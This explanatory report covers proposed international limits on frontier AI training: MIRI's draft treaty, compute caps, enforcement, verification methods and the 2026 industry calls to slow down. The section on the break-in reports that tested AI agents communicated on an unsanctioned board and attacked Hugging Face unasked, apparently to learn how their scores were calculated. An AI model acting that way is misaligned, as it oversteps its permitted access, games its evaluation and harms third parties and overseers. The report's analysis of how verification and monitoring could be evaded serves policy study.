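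To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, although its owner could keep using it for permitted work. With 16 chips, a developer would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limit of 16 is far below the threshold in the November 2026 American rule on data centres abroad. Countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster, but according to an appendix to the draft, the search for the smallest ones would probably last into the second year.

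A cap on compute would not stop researchers from finding ways to train stronger models with the same number of operations. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

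### Introducing and enforcing the agreement

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch one possible route:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce major training runs in advance.
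3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and more countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the safety problems, after which the world builds superintelligence with precautions in place.

The first two steps could be soft law and would require little sacrifice. Nearly all the sacrifice comes in the fourth step, so success with the early steps would not show that either government was willing to take it.

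Countries that stayed out would face a choice much like the one the Montreal Protocol created. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making machines, and the outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. MIRI also proposes banning imports of outsiders' AI services. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing power, and poorer ones would receive technical help. Taiwan would be unlikely to join as a state, but it could accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

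If a member suspects a violation, it first asks the other government to explain within five days. The next steps include closer monitoring, trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must explain the attack publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat is over. The other members agree not to retaliate. Non-members could face the same measures.

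Short-notice inspections need the Executive Council's approval, so under the consensus rule China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. But each would still have its own intelligence services, and neither would need the council's permission to impose sanctions or attack. For these two members, the agreement ultimately relies on each one's fear of how the other would respond to cheating.

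### Workable on paper, but without political support

Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that the political will to do so does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues repeated both judgements in the conference version of the paper, published in July 2026. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss, a groundswell of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers could change the politics. The last two do not require a disaster, but MIRI gives no example of either producing a limit this deep.

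The drafters' technical judgement is also out of date. In August 2025 they thought existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people run finished models. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, warned that in this situation inspectors would have to find out what people were using models for, which is much harder.

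### Objections and replies

Better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A single discovery can also speed up algorithmic progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought gains equal to about two years of normal progress.

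A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds raised the extreme case of someone building superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day. No compute cap could realistically prevent that. The drafters accept that their plan would fail against a method that needs few chips, so they rely on the research restrictions to keep anyone from finding one.

Those restrictions would be hard to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and governments would protect whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret project, but a handful of people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers could easily escape notice. Scher identifies verifying the research ban and finding small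 data centres as weak points of the plan.

The treaty's ban on research also raises concerns about freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, and AI research is a much larger and more open field than bomb design. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

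A long halt would also sacrifice the benefits of stronger general models. The drafters reply that people would keep today's models and could still build specialised systems, and that a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would be unacceptable in any other field. That argument will not persuade a government that puts the chance at one in ten thousand.

Some people who share MIRI's fears also object to the treaty, because they want to use stronger models, under tight control, to speed up research on AI safety. They think this could achieve more than decades of research without such help. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that those strong enough may be too dangerous to trust.

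Military enforcement could start a war. The drafters cite precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, has faced mainly sanctions. An attack on a data centre in Russia, or in China or the United States after one of them had left the agreement, could lead to nuclear war. A country that never joined would not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

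Scher and colleagues reply that governments may attack anyway if they believe a rival's project threatens their survival, and that clear rules would deter such projects and limit the use of force. This is plausible if all sides agree about the danger, but a government that considered its project harmless would see an attack on it as unprovoked.

The agreement would also concentrate power. Governments would track chips and researchers, and the United States and China could amend the text without other members' consent. The drafters admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they consider the present course worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is much weaker if superintelligence is far off, because people would then live with the surveillance for years while it prevented little.

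### How the agreement would end

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The draft's articles do not include these conditions. Similarly, Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed names conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose, although some had fixed terms. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union was to last 15 years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25.

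Good conditions for ending the treaty's limits are hard to write. A fixed end date is easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to leave the decision to them. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause one.

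Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members had not agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government might be more willing to sign this than an open-ended commitment. But Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough. At the rate of progress they cite, five years of unrestricted research on algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability more than 200-fold, so lifting the cap all at once could cause a sudden jump in capability. Finke envisages raising it gradually.

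A member might also want to leave early. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore proposes four months' notice, so that members could resume development in time to stay ahead.

MIRI's draft treaty requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. The country would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This protects the remaining members from a former member rushing to build superintelligence, but a country with a strong AI industry may refuse to join if leaving would mean giving up that industry.

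### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

Governments that are not yet convinced that AI development must halt could sign a treaty now that would require a halt only if a danger sign appeared. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a proposal of this kind, which Scholefield and colleagues set out in detail. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the technical and regulatory mechanisms that such a pause would need.

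A government that thinks the danger will never appear can more easily accept a treaty that requires members to stop only when a danger sign appears, because it expects to give up little beyond the cost of audits. The treaty would also be ready if a crisis made stronger action possible. But its members would have to recognise the danger sign and then stop. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's safety institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government that wanted to continue could also dispute alarming results, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

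One reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* objected that the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. Scher similarly compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is safer to brake before the edge is visible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage, and that fear of this can deter each side from seeking one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

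This approach needs no signed agreement and little trust, so governments could adopt it without a crisis. But each side has to see what the other is building, know what would provoke an attack, and be able to stop the project without starting a war. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear strike because it is gradual and partly hidden in software, so a government might attack too early or too late. MIRI's draft allows similar attacks as a last resort, but its inspections would let a country that had done nothing wrong prove it.

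### Resilience instead of limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Resilience includes repairing software flaws before attackers find them and detecting disease outbreaks early. A country can do much of this alone and benefit from it regardless of what its rivals do.

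Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, will be far cheaper than the defences against them. Attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defenders eventually win, and a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. A government unsure who is right can protect hospitals and power grids while negotiating a cap. MIRI's plan includes joint work to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

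## How limits on AI training could be verified

MIRI's draft treaty would be of little use to the United States or China if neither could tell whether the other was complying. An inspector would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are computing and whether any are missing from the count. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments and companies first declare their large chip clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened as described, that the rules allowed it, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody had left a large cluster off the list.

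A cheater can choose which of these checks to face. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five, a sensible cheater would build the hidden data centre, so the real chance of detection would be one in five. That would be too low to deter cheating even in the simplest version of the game described earlier, where the chance has to exceed one third.

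Baker and colleagues therefore want several methods for each check, grouped into six "layers", three that use technology and three that depend on people. If six methods each caught a violation one time in four and failed independently, together they would catch it 82 percent of the time. But a government running a secret project would try to defeat several methods at once, so the true figure would be lower.

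### How large a hidden site would have to be

Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, so this estimate again assumes that an Nvidia H100 runs at half its top speed for 8-bit numbers, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling for new models in MIRI's draft, would take about 11,700 chip-days, or 100 days on 117 chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. It also lists the compute ceilings in other proposed agreements, which go up to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows what a site would need to reach different ceilings in 100 days, and how the site would look from outside.

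| Size of training run | H100s needed | Power | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^24 FLOP** | 117 | 0.12 megawatts | Little more than a shipping container |
| **10^25 FLOP** | 1,170 | 1.2 megawatts | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital |
| **10^26 FLOP** | 11,700 | 12 megawatts | A large cooling plant beside a fairly small building |
| **10^27 FLOP** | 117,000 | 117 megawatts | A major industrial site |

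The developer would need twice as many chips if it trained with 16-bit numbers, which the H100 processes half as fast, and fewer if it used newer chips or trained for longer. But the differences between the rows are so large that satellites can still help enforce a ceiling of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP and can still do little to enforce one of 10^24.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellites can reliably detect uses about 10 megawatts. They rely on a single public study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records have a similar limit, because a steady load of one megawatt could belong to many kinds of business, and even 10 megawatts could be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that outsiders could not rule out that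 a government was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Because the chips come from only a few suppliers, inspectors could record each new one at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. They would then count the chips there and install cameras to show that none were removed. This needs no new technology and could start immediately, but the host government would have to let foreign inspectors in.

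Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the inspector would time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a five-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main difficulty, since someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

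Chips already in use would be harder to account for than new ones. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips, and public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain untraced. A million H100s could carry out a 10^27 FLOP training run in 12 days. That is a worst case, since the untraced chips probably belong to many small owners, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips across borders without their appearing in official records. The first count under a treaty would therefore be the least certain, but if inspectors tracked all new chips from then on, the uncertainty would shrink as the untraced chips wore out.

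### Security features inside the chips

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to learn what the chips are doing. One of the six layers does this with security features built into the chips. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code, data and model in every job. *Confidential computing* runs a job in an encrypted area that even the chip's owner can't read. Inspectors could test a model there and see only the result.

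This layer would show most clearly what a chip is doing and, if it worked properly, would expose few secrets. Several companies already sell chips with such features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the protection does not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, and frontier training uses thousands of them.

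A government would also have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed, made or tampered with. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Network taps and power sensors

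Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can add them to existing data centres and engineers can design them for security instead of speed. Baker and colleagues describe two layers of verification that use such devices.

Network taps copy the data that passes through a cable. Inspectors can compare this data with the work the operator declared, but the copies would contain valuable secrets, including parts of the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap that sends the inspector only *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct the data. The inspector can later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data for a sealed computer to examine. A glass splitter in the cable gives the operator an identical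 copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

The design covers only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It should make it very hard to send a forbidden model out unnoticed, but it would not stop someone from training one inside. Inspectors would have to tap the much faster links between chips to see the training itself. Baker and colleagues think the most complete version would need redesigned hardware.

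Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler control on those links. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly between groups. A finished model could still answer questions, since sending text requires little data. Large-scale training would become inefficient, because the groups would constantly have to exchange updates to the model. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code.

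The other layer uses sensors that measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, which reveal much less than a copy of the traffic. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted activity (running a model or standing idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in several ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds.

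The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings or accept slower detection. The test used a small model on one chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector. The method also relies on a first recording, and if the operator tampers with it, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

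### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The remaining three layers need little new technology. In a whistleblower programme, employees could report violations confidentially to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards and regular in-person meetings to make it harder for a government to silence people. Frontier models have needed many staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, not counting most of the people who built the data centres. Secrets would be fairly safe if employees could report only on agreed subjects. The programme would fail if a government used a small, loyal team, which becomes easier as AI does more of the research.

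Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. Limiting the questions to agreed topics would again protect secrets. Well-prepared people can lie, and more reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can monitor AI training through informants, intercepted messages and satellites without the other side's consent. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* calls methods that need little or no access "national technical means", a term from arms control. Powerful states, at least, can use such methods now. But no agreement limits which secrets a spy takes, and an agency may refuse to publish its evidence for fear of exposing its sources, so other members would have to trust the accuser. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term,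 Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs.

These layers also protect the technical ones from tampering, because secretly changing a chip's design or rewiring a monitored data centre would involve engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

### Recomputing samples of a training run

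Training changes a model in many small steps, and developers regularly save copies along the way. If a company declares what code and data it used to train a model, an inspector can check the claim by picking one stretch of the run at random, loading the copy saved at its start, repeating the steps with the declared code and data, and comparing the result with the copy saved at the end. If the company used different data or a different method, the two should not match.

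*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version in which inspectors can check many such blocks at once. Hashes show whether anyone has altered the saved records. The recomputed numbers only have to match within a small tolerance, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. Cankaya thinks operators could make exact repetition possible by recording details such as the chip type, the software and the number of requests processed together. A company might also invent records of training that never took place, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

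Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and they recompute *n* records chosen at random, they have a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya calculates the following chances, assuming that a check always exposes a false record.

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% |
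| **300** | 95% | 26% |
| **1,000** | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| **3,000** | Nearly 100% | 95% |

These chances are the same for a small data centre and a huge one, so the huge one doesn't require more samples. However, a small share of a huge data centre's work can be a lot of computing. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 8.6 × 10^26 operations, and one percent of that is more than eight times MIRI's ceiling for a new model.

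The same difficulty affects *compute accounting*, in which inspectors add up the chip-hours used by verified jobs and ask what the chips did the rest of the time. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 99.9 percent of the work at such a site. Baker and colleagues expect taps and sensors to be most useful where larger errors are acceptable. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to verify, since the whole site could not reach it in 100 days.

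### Confidence against confidentiality

Repeating part of a training run requires a computer that holds the model, the code and the data, which are the secrets a developer most wants to protect. Inspectors who could copy everything and study it on their own computers would be very confident in the result, but no company or government would allow that.

Cankaya proposes a sealed set of computers inside the operator's data centre. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each supply one machine, each made by a different manufacturer. The machines would receive the same records and run the same checks, and the system would release an answer only if their results matched. The answer would normally show little more than whether the records had passed.

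A check that releases less information protects secrets better, but a bare "no" doesn't tell the inspector whether the cause was cheating, a broken chip or a software error. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation, but a cheater can always blame a malfunction if they excuse every error. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how they will investigate a failed check and how much more the operator must then reveal. Human inspectors who can ask follow-up questions would find more than a fixed test, but they would also learn more of the operator's secrets. AI inspectors might do the same work and then have their memories wiped, if both sides trusted them.

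Cryptography could eventually remove the need for the sealed room. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. The obstacle is that these proofs are slow to produce. In a test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) through a medium-sized language model took more than 13 minutes.

### Prototypes, money and time

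Researchers have begun to build some of this equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot system, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies develop such tools, so they have an interest in presenting them as promising.

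More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed AI verification at a workshop in May 2026. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. Customers and developers would find such proof useful even without a treaty. A compute cap depends on proving how much computing a training run used, which the participants treated as a subject for future research.

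Estimates of readiness vary with the device:

- **Inspectors and cameras.** Scher and Thiergart think governments could use them at once.
- **A gateway that sends only hashes.** Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.
- **Secure processors attached to existing AI chips.** Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, before installing it.
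- **Most other methods.** Scher and Thiergart expected them to need years of research.

A demonstration device is far from a system that can withstand a hostile government. Even after a successful test, factories might have to make millions of sensors, and both sides would have to check them.

Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for secure add-on devices in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware methods. Together, these sums would buy at most about 470 H100 chips. The workshop's organisers offered further small grants in 2026, and the funder Coefficient Giving started a programme to help people found organisations in the field.

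### Where counting compute stops working

All the technical layers work best when dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips in a few places. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so inspectors may have to watch data centres that would once have been too small to matter. More efficient training methods also make smaller sites sufficient. Satellites could probably find a site with 11,700 H100s. If the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a run that takes that many chips today will take 3,900 next year and 1,300 the year after, and satellites would probably miss a site with only 1,300.

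Limits on training also do not cover what people do with a finished model, such as having thousands of copies work on better AI designs. Checking for such uses would be far more intrusive than measuring power. Cankaya's system would keep evidence of each use so that the sealed computers could examine a sample. It could not do this for models whose weights are already public, because anyone with a few suitable chips can run a copy.

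Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They think governments could instead use verification to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up. This aim is more modest than the halt MIRI proposes, which would last perhaps several decades.

### What nuclear inspectors counted

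The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material and, for planning, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A compute threshold similarly marks the amount of computing that might produce a dangerous model. States declare their material and plants, and inspectors check the records, take samples and install sealed cameras. They also compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms or pipes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools one by one with possible equivalents for AI.

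Countries at first gave the International Atomic Energy Agency access mainly to the sites they had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities. In 1997 the agency's members approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it. An AI agreement that checked only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way. It would also have a problem that the nuclear agency does not, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same.

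The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of weapons and bases, and the treaty set out which sites inspectors could visit under escort, how often and with what equipment. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Cankaya seeks the same compromise for AI, in which the inspector learns a number and little else. But a missile is a large object with one purpose, while the same AI chip may train a forbidden model and later recommend films.

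Even in the older field of nuclear treaty verification, it has been difficult to build electronic devices that both sides trust. Cankaya writes that researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with very simple devices. Some of these could measure a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed.

### Whether verification has to come first

In nuclear arms control, verification tools were sometimes developed before the agreement. The United States began Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, while governments were still negotiating a test ban. The 1963 treaty banned only tests detectable from abroad, and the first Vela satellites were launched a week after it took effect. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, applied to launchers that satellites could already count.

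At other times, governments had the tools to verify an agreement but lacked the political will. Inspectors could count missiles without new technology, but the Soviet Union refused extensive inspections on its territory until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in the 1980s. The dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year for underground tests was also more about access than instruments.

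In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990, largely because of doubts about measuring the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, which helped negotiators agree on new inspection rules. Governments can therefore sign a treaty before they settle how to verify it, but in this case settling verification took 16 years.

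The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will sign a treaty without inspections if they think a rival would gain little by cheating. Few governments would think that about a deep cap on AI. Governments would therefore need working verification before such a cap took effect, though not before negotiating or signing an agreement.

Verification might not require the most advanced tools. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. In the extreme case, inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about its models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback if other checks leave too much doubt. A total halt at known sites is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others, but much harder to accept. Better tools would make an agreement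 easier to accept by letting companies continue permitted work and protect their secrets.

For that reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research done now can improve the prospects for later agreements. Research can't make an agreement attractive to a government that sees no danger or would rather race. But if a crisis or a change of opinion makes governments willing to agree, the opportunity may pass before engineers can finish equipment that takes years to develop. Governments that had already counted their chips and tested inspections on a few data centres could begin with those measures.

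## The companies' calls for a slower pace in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

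The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, so signing required little of their employers. Signing could still help in a trust dilemma, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

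### From a break-in to the Security Council

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage.

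In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI threatens humanity. Berkowitz credits the resignation with bringing the debate about AI safety to the wider public (*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Members of Congress, who faced elections in November, began demanding action.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

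Amodei had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
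2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

Three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). A company can claim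 to meet that standard at almost any speed, since nobody else knows how fast it could have gone.

On 23 September the company heads took their appeal to the UN Security Council, in a briefing that ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had announced the day before. Altman warned there that "we could lose control of the future to AI," according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Council can impose obligations on every state, as it did over terrorist financing in 2001, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

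### Amodei's scale of agreements

Amodei also ranked the agreements that rival governments might reach, from easiest to hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the first three. The table adds what a government would give up under each and what its rival would need to check.

| Agreement | What a government gives up | What a rival needs to check |
|---|---|---|
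| **Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons** | Very little, unless it wants those weapons | Whether anyone is secretly using AI this way |
| **Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body** | Some time and some freedom to decide what its companies release | Whether the tests were thorough and the results genuine |
| **Speed limit on recursive self-improvement** | Part of the advantage of using AI to build better AI | How developers use their own models internally |
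| **Full pacing or a pause** | Much of what it hopes to gain from stronger models, for as long as the limit lasts | What every large data centre is doing |

The first kind of agreement would require little new from states, because nearly all of them have already renounced biological weapons. The speed limit would require the leading countries to give something up. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

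The comparison with missiles is imperfect because satellites could count launchers, while a speed limit on AI research would govern work done on a company's own computers. A few extra missiles would not have changed the balance much, but a cheater's gains in AI would compound because each better model would help build the next. Like other rules that permit some uses of AI and forbid others, a speed limit would be easier to accept than a complete halt but harder to verify.

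### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them, which he considers a serious threat to national security.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, the gap that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, measured for a leading Chinese model in April. If they work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of ordinary progress, so they gain eight months for safety work. The more gently they slow down, the longer the lead lasts, but the gain is always eight months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

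The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes this. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but if Chinese progress fell by a quarter in the example, the lead would last 32 months and the gain would double to 16 months.

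A country can also extend its lead by holding its rival back, and Amodei supports stricter chip export controls for that reason. This makes the plan's third step somewhat harder, since the United States would be asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind.

Others think no likely lead is long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

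### Objections and the antitrust problem

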